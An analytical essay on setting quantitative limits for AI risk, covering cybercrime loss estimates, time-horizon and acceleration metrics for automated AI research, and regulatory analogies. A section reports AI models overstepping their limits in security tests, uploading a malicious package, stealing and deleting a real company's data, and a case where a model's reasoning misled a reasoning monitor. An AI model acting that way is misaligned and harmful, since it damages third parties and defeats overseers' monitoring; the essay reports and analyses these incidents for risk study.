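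Murray and colleagues collected human estimates for one of the nine scenarios, because collecting them for all nine would have taken too long. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate estimates in the role of five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked these for implausible values.

Claude also judged the small-firm scenario. Its most likely values for criminals with the best AI of autumn 2025 give a total about 2.5 times the baseline:

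12 groups × 215 attacks × 11% × $0.91 million = $258 million a year

Most of the increase comes from the better chance of success. But multiplying the most likely values leaves out their uncertainty. In the full simulation, the total has a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion, and its most likely value is only $103 million. AI could still add to losses, because a few combinations of high values produce very large losses that raise the average far above the most likely total. Murray and colleagues therefore measure uplift by comparing averages.

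The nine people expected much more uplift than Claude did. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the losses were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these differences, so the increase in total losses that people predicted could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. There is no outcome data to show which is closer. The people also disagreed more about these quantities as the tasks got harder, so the curve is least certain for the most capable models.

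Some individual answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Claude sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model.

AI raises estimated losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowers them in two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Claude said losses would fall in those two because the AI tools of 2025 would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall comes from how Claude changed the ranges. Some baseline ranges extended much further above the most likely value than below it, and Claude replaced them with narrower, more even ones. That lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

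An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), defends the use of opinion by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on expert elicitation. That is a fair precedent for the procedure, but nobody can test a hypothetical ransomware gang the way engineers can test a pump. Controlled trials such as RAND's would be better evidence where they are possible. Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions, and say they published them so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

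### The $500 billion baseline

A regulator would want to know about losses from all cybercrime, not just one scenario. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 earlier estimates of the yearly global cost, then made their own from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on security. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* breaks the cost down into about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses to businesses and $100 billion in defence spending. The total is about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

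The surveys usefully include losses that victims never report to the police. But each survey covers only one country, and scaling the results to the world accounts for some of that tenfold interval. The total also leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation, which are hard to price.

With a baseline of $500 billion a year, even a 0.2% increase in losses would add $1 billion, and a 2% increase would add $10 billion. *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, an online essay about even larger baselines, objects that any software that made criminals 1% more productive would then cause more than $10 billion in damage, and asks whether useful software should be banned for that reason. The objection is nearly as strong at $500 billion. A limit on added yearly losses would restrict spreadsheets and faster laptops unless the regulator also counted their benefits to everyone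 else.

### The $68 billion estimate

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues used the $500 billion baseline to estimate what Claude Mythos Preview would add if anybody could use it. They divided the baseline among ten kinds of crime. For each kind, they assumed how many extra attempts AI would cause and how many of those would succeed. Stealing passwords by fake email, for example, starts from 80 million attempts a year, with a loss of $10,000 each time one succeeds:

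80 million × 20% = 16 million extra attempts

16 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The ten kinds together come to $67.9 billion a year, which is 14% of the baseline. The figure moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Added losses per year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
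| Model never completes the cyber range | $49.9 billion |
| Model completes the range in 20% of attempts | $55.9 billion |
| Defensive AI prevents 25% of the added low-skill crime | $55.5 billion |
| Defensive AI prevents 50% of it | $43.1 billion |
| Defensive AI prevents 75% of it | $30.7 billion |
| Existing criminals also reach the higher success rates | about $164 billion |
| Only vetted users have access | $0.3 billion |

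The range score has little effect on the estimate. A model that never completes the range is still estimated to add $49.9 billion in losses, because almost three-quarters of the central estimate comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, invoice fraud and basic malware, and that part of the calculation doesn't use any test results. Since the estimated losses are already this high at a score of zero, the curve is of little use for deciding which score is too high.

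Where Anterola and colleagues do use the range score, they treat it as the success rate against real companies. Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, so they assume that 60% of the extra AI-assisted attacks on large firms succeed. Multiplying the probabilities for each stage of such an attack, taken from the small-firm ransomware scenario, gives 8.4%. They report both figures but don't resolve the conflict. At 8.4%, attacks on large firms would add $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion, and the total would fall to about $52 billion. The 60% seems too high because the range has no defenders.

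Another assumption makes the total too low. The calculation counts only extra attempts, which assumes that existing criminals would not use the new model. If existing password thieves also succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the added losses from password theft would be $35.2 billion, not $19.2 billion. Making the same change for all six kinds of crime in which AI raises the success rate gives the $164 billion in the table.

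Defensive AI could matter more than the table suggests. Anterola and colleagues apply it only to the crime that AI adds, so their estimate of added losses can never fall below zero. But a bank that uses AI to catch fraud will also catch some fraud that would have happened without AI. If defensive AI prevented 14% of existing cybercrime, it would offset the entire $67.9 billion in added losses. Nobody has measured how much it prevents, so even the direction of AI's net effect on losses is uncertain. Murray and colleagues left defenders out, arguing that attackers usually adopt new tools faster.

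The last row of the table depends on the weakest evidence. It assumes that vetting users would remove 99.9% of the added harm from the least skilled criminals, but Anterola and colleagues have no source for that figure. They calculate that safeguards would bring the added losses below $1 billion a year only if they cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows. Auditors could use that percentage as a target, but the calculation doesn't establish whether any company meets it.

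### Measured, elicited and assumed

The inputs to the two models have very different kinds of support:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Ransoms and recovery costs | Company surveys and payment records |
| Mythos Preview's success on the range | Measured in ten attempts |
| $500 billion baseline | Two national surveys, scaled up, plus security spending |
| AI's effect on small-firm ransomware | Elicited from nine people, and separately from Claude |
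| AI's effect on the other eight scenarios | Elicited from Claude |
| Division of the baseline into ten crimes | Assumed, and fitted to the total |
| Number of extra attempts | Assumed |
| Effect of filters and vetting | Assumed |

Researchers could replace some of the assumptions with existing records. Anterola and colleagues assign $155 billion of the baseline to ransomware and related takeovers of company networks. In the small-firm scenario, a victim's total loss is about five times the expected ransom. Applying that ratio to the $813 million in ransoms that Chainalysis counted gives worldwide losses of about $4 billion. Chainalysis surely misses some payments, and a large firm may lose far more than five times the ransom, but these two factors would have to account for a nearly fortyfold gap. Anterola and colleagues want to replace the whole division of the baseline with figures from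 victim surveys, breach records and insurance claims, so that researchers could reject each row separately.

### Do recorded losses show a rise?

Cybercrime happens constantly and leaves records, so forecasts about it can be publicly shown to be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly loss figures show no effect, that is significant evidence against the model.

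The FBI publishes the best-known official figures, based on complaints from US victims. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the number of complaints, and SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 losses.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | +17% |
| Reported losses | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
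| Average loss per complaint | $19,300 | $20,700 | +7% |

A 26% rise is larger than the 14% implied by the $68 billion estimate, but it doesn't confirm the estimate, because no model with Mythos Preview's abilities existed in 2025. Losses reported to the FBI had also risen by a third the year before, and they were already growing before AI hacking tools became useful. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017.

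The increase in complaints could mean more crime or more victims who know where to complain. Losses from cryptocurrency fraud rose from $9.2 billion to $11.3 billion, according to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026). That rise accounts for about half of the total increase in losses. AI may have helped some of those fraudsters, but the spread of cryptocurrency would have helped them anyway. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that fraud made up almost 85% of reported losses, so the total mostly reflects money people were tricked into sending, rather than losses from the kind of break-in a cyber range tests.

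In 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. SecureWorld calls this figure a floor, because many victims can't tell that a message or voice came from AI. It may well be a floor for losses from fraud that involved AI, but the losses AI added could be smaller, since some of those frauds would have worked without it.

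beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America puts true US losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, up 25.8% in a year, with $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. The federation built its estimate on the FBI's data. Both of its 2025 figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, and the growth rate is the same. The estimate is a reminder of how much crime goes unreported, but it adds no independent evidence about the trend.

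The FBI has not yet published a total for 2026, the year that matters most. It published the 2025 figures in April 2026, so the next set should appear in spring 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in late November, but its statement didn't cover losses.

Even the 2026 total will probably not show whether the forecast was right. A 14% rise would add about $2.8 billion to the FBI's figure, but cryptocurrency fraud alone added $2.1 billion last year, so a rise of that size could have other causes. Recorded losses also reflect the work of defenders, which the $68 billion estimate leaves out. Software makers are fixing flaws faster, and banks use AI to detect fraud. If losses stay flat, the forecast may have been too high, or it may have been right and defenders prevented the extra losses.

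Yearly figures are better at ruling out extreme forecasts. If every ransomware gang had unrestricted AI and losses rose tenfold, the increase would be visible in ransom payments, even with noisy data. Yearly figures can't rule out forecasts of rare disasters in the same way. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concludes that self-spreading programs that damage data could add billions of dollars a year in losses if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build the most powerful kind of exploit. An average of $2 billion a year could mean one $20 billion worm per decade, in which case nine years without one would be weak evidence against the forecast.

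Insurance claims would be a better test than complaints, because an insurer knows how many firms it covers and can calculate losses per firm. Changes in victims' willingness to contact the FBI would not affect that rate. But insurers change their prices and exclusions, and insured firms may be better defended than others, so analysts would have to follow similar firms on similar policies.

Comparing kinds of crime would also help test the $68 billion estimate, which implies that losses rise by 24% for password theft and by 12% for ransomware against large firms. If ransomware losses rose much faster than password theft losses, the estimate's assumptions about how AI helps criminals would be wrong, even if its total were right.

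Researchers can also study attacks in which criminals are known to have used AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes one study that used more than 12,000 such incidents to identify the most expensive steps in an attack and estimate how much AI cuts their cost. The study did not estimate added losses. Comparing losses from AI-assisted and ordinary attacks would not directly give that figure, because the most competent criminals may be the first to adopt AI, and they would have stolen more than others even without it.

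### The five questions for cybercrime

The dose is a test score, which anyone can reproduce, but models soon approach the maximum score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench in autumn 2025. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test because it could no longer distinguish between them. Some of the scores also have little to do with the crime. Murray and colleagues had no test of negotiation, so they used Cybench as a proxy for AI's effect on ransom negotiations, partly because it includes cryptography puzzles. They acknowledge that it fits poorly.

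Financial losses are easier to count than hypothetical deaths, but the loss figures and the legal limit cover different things. The $500 billion includes what firms spend on defence, while California's SB 53 sets its limit at $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. Most of the $68 billion comes from millions of small thefts, none of which would come near the legal definition of a catastrophe.

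There is good data on what cyberattacks cost, but little on what AI changes. To link the two, Anterola and colleagues rely on nine people's opinions about one scenario, a language model's estimates for nine scenarios, and their own assumptions.

In an elicitation, unlike a trial, experts can assess an AI model that doesn't exist yet, but they disagree most about such models. An expert body could make the procedure a convention, as toxicologists did with the factor of 100, but it would first have to choose between human and simulated experts, whose predicted increases can differ more than tenfold.

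The link between ability and losses changes as criminals and their victims adapt. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them, which changes the stages of the attack and the cost of recovery. In the survey that supplied the recovery costs, the average cost across firms of all sizes fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. A limit set in dollars could therefore become much looser or stricter within a year even if the AI models it covers don't change.

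## Autonomy and automated AI research: thresholds without a modelled harm

Estimates of the harm from AI-assisted cybercrime are rough, but they are in dollars, and police and insurers already record some of the losses. AI companies also track two dangers that have no comparable measure of harm. One is that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it. The other is that AI speeds up AI research so much that society can't adapt in time.

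### Why neither danger has an agreed chain of steps

A ransomware gang wants money, so a modeller can work out most of the steps it has to take. Misalignment is a much broader category, which for Shah and colleagues includes everything from a system that gives answers it knows to be wrong to one that escapes its developer's control. A modeller who doesn't know what the system would be trying to do can't list the steps it would take, let alone estimate how likely each one is.

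Automated research would do harm only indirectly. Anterola and colleagues expect faster progress to leave defenders less time to prepare for each new model, and perhaps to produce models that people understand less well. That would worsen the biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks without adding a separate way for people to die. They think modelling the harm isn't feasible yet because nothing like it has happened before. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems could do research that yields more and better AI systems, which then do more research.

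Highway engineers can defend a speed limit with records of crashes at different speeds, but nobody has records of how different rates of AI progress affect a society. Shah and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them.

### Three thresholds for automated research

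The companies' thresholds for automated research therefore mention speed and leave out harm. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording in force by July 2026:

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the rate of AI progress, if automated research plausibly explains much of the increase | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, kept up for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
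| Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially accelerating" after the company uses a model for AI development | Historical rates |

Two of the three thresholds contain numbers, which none of the biological thresholds did. Anthropic explains what it means by doubling. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double speed would bring two ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

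Twice and five times sound far apart, but the two thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress. If "several months" means three:

Anthropic: 2 × 12 months − 12 months = 12 months of extra progress

OpenAI: 5 × 3 months − 3 months = 12 months of extra progress

The match holds only over those periods. A company whose progress doubled and stayed doubled would meet Anthropic's condition on speed within a year but would never meet OpenAI's, even though it would be five years ahead of the trend after five years. Anterola and colleagues propose the fivefold version as a common minimum because it is the more permissive of the two, so all three companies have implicitly accepted it. Their acceptance is not evidence that progress at four times the trend is safe.

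### The time horizon

Any threshold for the speed of progress needs a measure of ability. The best-known one is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It runs each AI model six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve, a smooth S shape, to the relation between task length and the model's success. The curve can be written as:

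probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%. A hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1 would have an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

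A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may also be far from even. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

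METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting the same shape of curve that toxicologists use to find a median lethal dose, the amount of a substance that kills half the animals that receive it. Task length corresponds to the dose, and the model corresponds to the animal. The model fails more often on longer tasks, just as larger doses kill more animals, and its time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time.

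The resemblance is only statistical. Toxicity tests measure death, which a limit on a poison is meant to prevent, whereas METR's tests measure success at programming tasks, which most customers pay for. To set a limit on time horizons, a regulator would need a second curve relating time horizon to injuries or losses, and METR's tests provide no data for one.

### A working week, give or take

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

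Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

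Each horizon estimate is very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks, and for many of those it had estimated how long humans would take instead of measuring it. By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tests gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

Errors also come from the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in these times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be 5 or 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the growth rate.

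Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem that affects comparisons over time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

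Real work is also messier than tests that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam compared this with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI, which put the horizons on real work at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

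Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from a different index, and when Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Still, a limit of, say, 40 hours would depend heavily on whose tasks the regulator used.

### Five times faster than trend

Since the growth rate is more reliable than the level, a limit on the rate has some appeal. Anterola and colleagues propose stricter treatment for a model that causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. By May 2026 they thought that METR's tests were nearly too easy to measure this, so they chose the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI merges many tests into one scale. The calculation compares a company's new model with one it released at least three months earlier:

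rate = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between releases

The company crosses the line if this rate is at least five times the baseline. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. On that trend:

14 ÷ 4 = 3.5 points in a normal quarter

3.5 × 5 = 17.5 points in a quarter to cross the line

Anterola and colleagues tried the method on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. The model scored 161, and 134 days earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4. This was well short of the fivefold line but above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, so whether Mythos Preview met that threshold would depend on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

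A similar calculation for OpenAI shows how sensitive the ratio is to changes in scoring. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, a score of 162. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. A gain of 12 points in about four months is 36 a year, or 2.6 times the trend. But Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, while Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November listed it at 169. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose by three, the gain was only nine points and the ratio 1.9. A scoring change can therefore move a score by almost as much as a normal quarter of progress, so a regulator would have to fix the version of the index in advance.

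A more basic objection in *General capability* (Lewis 2026) is that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no measure with units of equal size. "Five times faster" has a clear meaning only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. If time horizons double every four months, for example, progress counted in doublings is steady and never reaches five times its starting speed, but progress counted in hours does so after about nine months. Anterola and colleagues would count in doublings for any score that grows exponentially. This is sensible, but a company that disliked the result could argue for another convention.

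A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee useful research. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the index's two top-scoring models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anterola and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that the index only has to capture how fast abilities change, not every ability that matters.

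### Why the line detects acceleration late

Researchers can use a model only after it exists, so a jump in its score reflects help from earlier models. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is backward-looking and that progress would probably be even faster by the time a model crossed it. They consider this acceptable for a minimum standard that every company should be willing to adopt.

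The delay matters more than it would for most hazards. At five times the trend, AI would make 15 months of normal progress in the three months needed to confirm the acceleration. Testing and publication take further time. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and they appeared 47 days later, on 9 November. At that rate, AI would make nearly eight months of normal progress in 47 days. A company could lengthen the delay by using a model internally and postponing its release, and Anterola and colleagues think outside audits may be needed to prevent that.

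A radiation badge also shows a dose only after the worker has received it. The badge is still useful because one month's dose is usually far below the level that does detectable harm, so the employer has time to act. Nobody knows whether five times the trend is far below a dangerous speed or far above it.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Earlier warning would have to come from the research itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate.

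The share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, the same staff would get through 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as much work. On the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the output and 80% to multiply it by five. The real effect could be smaller, because people spend time supervising, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. If the ratings are consistent, the rise from under 1% in six months is more striking than the 26% itself.

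An experiment can measure speed directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. METR could repeat the experiment with each new model. But the pilot covered only one task that a computer can score, and much of research is deciding what to try.

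Most of the other evidence comes from the companies and is hard to check. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said, among other things, that a staff survey had too few respondents and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

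Anthropic later gave METR much more access. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was accelerating progress there, possibly by a factor of two. Anthropic's own threshold names that rate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that one remaining chart also fits quite well with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. An expert body could not tell from the published version whether the rate was 1.63 or 2.

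METR also thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

### Break-ins during security tests

There is more direct evidence about models acting beyond what their operators intended. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products.

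- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.
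- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the task and couldn't.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, treated the problem mainly as an operational failure because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic changed its view after rerunning Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued the task recklessly.

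These are real cases of misalignment in production models, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted them. They are also narrow, because the models kept working on their assigned tasks and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other copies. The cases are good evidence that a capable model can do damage without secret aims of its own, but they give little support to a scenario in which an AI system pursues such aims.

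### Why four incidents give no rate

Anthropic found the first three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four in total:

3 in 141,000 = one in 47,000

4 in 481 million = one in 120 million

The second figure is more than 2,500 times lower than the first, although the models behaved no better. The right denominator is the number of times a model had a hard task, an open connection and a reason to look outside, and neither figure uses it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the first three incidents were not part of a "controlled, experimental comparison".

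Anthropic then built such a comparison by recreating parts of the incidents in simulation. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI, whose models had broken out of a test environment in July, built a similar test. Its *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time, but doesn't give the number of trials. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%.

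Those percentages are useful for comparing models, but they apply to situations that testers designed to elicit harmful behaviour. To estimate expected harm, an assessor would also need to know how often such situations arise in ordinary use and how much damage follows. Anthropic is also cautious about applying the results to real systems because the simulated models' output, in this case correctly, described their surroundings as simulated before they did anything harmful.

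### Loss of control in words

Anthropic has assessed the risk that its models might sabotage its work or safeguards, but it states the result in words. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives Anthropic's conclusion for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible", which one reader might take to mean one in 100 and another one in 100,000. METR thought Anthropic generally presented the evidence clearly in a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. That helps readers judge the argument, but it doesn't give regulators a number to compare with an acceptable risk.

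A modeller could try SaferAI's six-step method, but its estimate of losses without AI would provide no starting point, because loss of control over AI can't happen without AI. In November 2025, METR (2025) still planned to develop better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control.

An event tree of the kind used for reactors could also understate the risk if it treated a model's harmful attempts and a monitor's misses as independent. Suppose that a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000 and that a monitoring program misses one attempt in 20. If the two are independent, one task in 20,000 leads to undetected harm. But Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to accept that the environment was simulated. If the reasoning behind harmful attempts misleads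 the monitor half the time, the figure is one in 2,000, which is ten times higher. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour reliably in tests.

### The five questions for autonomy

The dose is either a model's ability, measured in hours of human work or points on an index, or the rate at which that ability grows. Anyone with the tests can measure both, but each added hour or point may not represent the same gain in ability, and models can do far worse on real work than on tests.

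There is no agreed harm to link to AI autonomy or automated research. The companies' thresholds for automated research specify only faster progress, which could bring forward cures as well as weapons. Harms from misalignment such as break-ins and deleted records can be counted, but they are much smaller than the catastrophes the thresholds are meant to prevent.

There is good data on how well models perform tasks, and a little experimental data on how much they speed up research. Simulations show how often some models overstep their instructions when given an incentive to do so. None of these studies measures injuries or financial losses, and much of the evidence on faster research is confidential.

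METR can extrapolate the growth of time horizons over the next few months with some confidence, but nobody has an agreed method for inferring a greater chance of catastrophe from a longer horizon. More capable models also need not behave worse. Mythos 5.1, for example, overstepped less often than Mythos 5.

The relation is also unstable. Within months, new training changed how often models misbehaved. Anthropic's threshold is also hard to apply because it compares progress with the rate expected without significant help from AI. As AI takes over more of the research, there is less unaided work from which to estimate that rate. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2024 baseline, avoids this problem, but each year it becomes a worse guide to how fast people would be progressing on their own.

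## Whether a defensible limit needs a dose-response curve

None of the five AI cases has a measured relation between what a model can do and how much harm follows. A sceptic could use that to argue against AI limits in general:

1. Experts with the power to set limits can defend a limit only by tracing it to a measured relation between exposure and harm.
2. No area of AI risk has such a relation.
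3. So no expert body can yet set a defensible AI limit.

The conclusion follows if both claims are true, but whether they are depends largely on what "defend" means. Defending a limit could mean showing that it keeps harm below a stated level, or only that it is a reasonable rule given current knowledge and treats everyone alike. The daily limit for aspartame meets the second standard but not the first, because nobody knows how much risk remains at 40 mg per kg of body weight.

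Regulators have set limits without a dose-response curve. The X-ray tolerance dose of the 1930s came before anyone had measured how radiation dose relates to cancer, and the Delaney Clause applies regardless of dose. But these precedents show only that a limit can exist without a curve, not that it can be defended without one, and many workplace limits from 1971 have lasted with little justification of any kind. Limits whose makers can give a reason for the level they chose are a better test of whether a defensible limit needs a curve.

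### Aviation's one in a billion

The US target for aircraft systems, no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, has no dose in it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains in its guidance where the figure came from. Aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" by the agency's own account, that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the risk:

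1 in 1 million × 10% = 1 in 10 million

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

Engineers can't check this target by flying a new aircraft, because a fleet of 5,000, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 67 years to reach a billion hours. Instead, they test the parts and use the failure rates to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires three independent units to fail in the same hour, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in that hour, the combined chance is one in a billion.

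So aviation has a defensible number without a dose-response curve, which shows that experts don't always need one. The sceptic can reply that aviation has something just as good, because component tests connect the design to the chance of a crash and accident records show whether the calculations were roughly right. AI has neither for its worst harms. The three units also fail independently only because nobody is trying to break them all at once, whereas an attacker might try to. This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it changes the argument. An expert body needs some tested link between the thing it limits and the harm, and a dose-response curve is one form of that link.

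According to Koessler and colleagues, maritime regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death risked, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation partly because it has "good statistical data". An AI regulator could borrow an acceptable risk in the same way, although revenue would miss benefits such as scientific advances. The regulator would still lack an estimate of AI's actual risk to compare with the borrowed figure.

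### Computing thresholds

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Illinois uses the same figure. In both states, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

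Nobody derived either number from deaths or losses. Lawmakers can defend them on practical grounds, since a developer knows roughly how much computing a model will need before training starts, and models trained with more computing have tended to be more capable. A mistake also does fairly little harm when exceeding the limit leads mainly to tests and paperwork.

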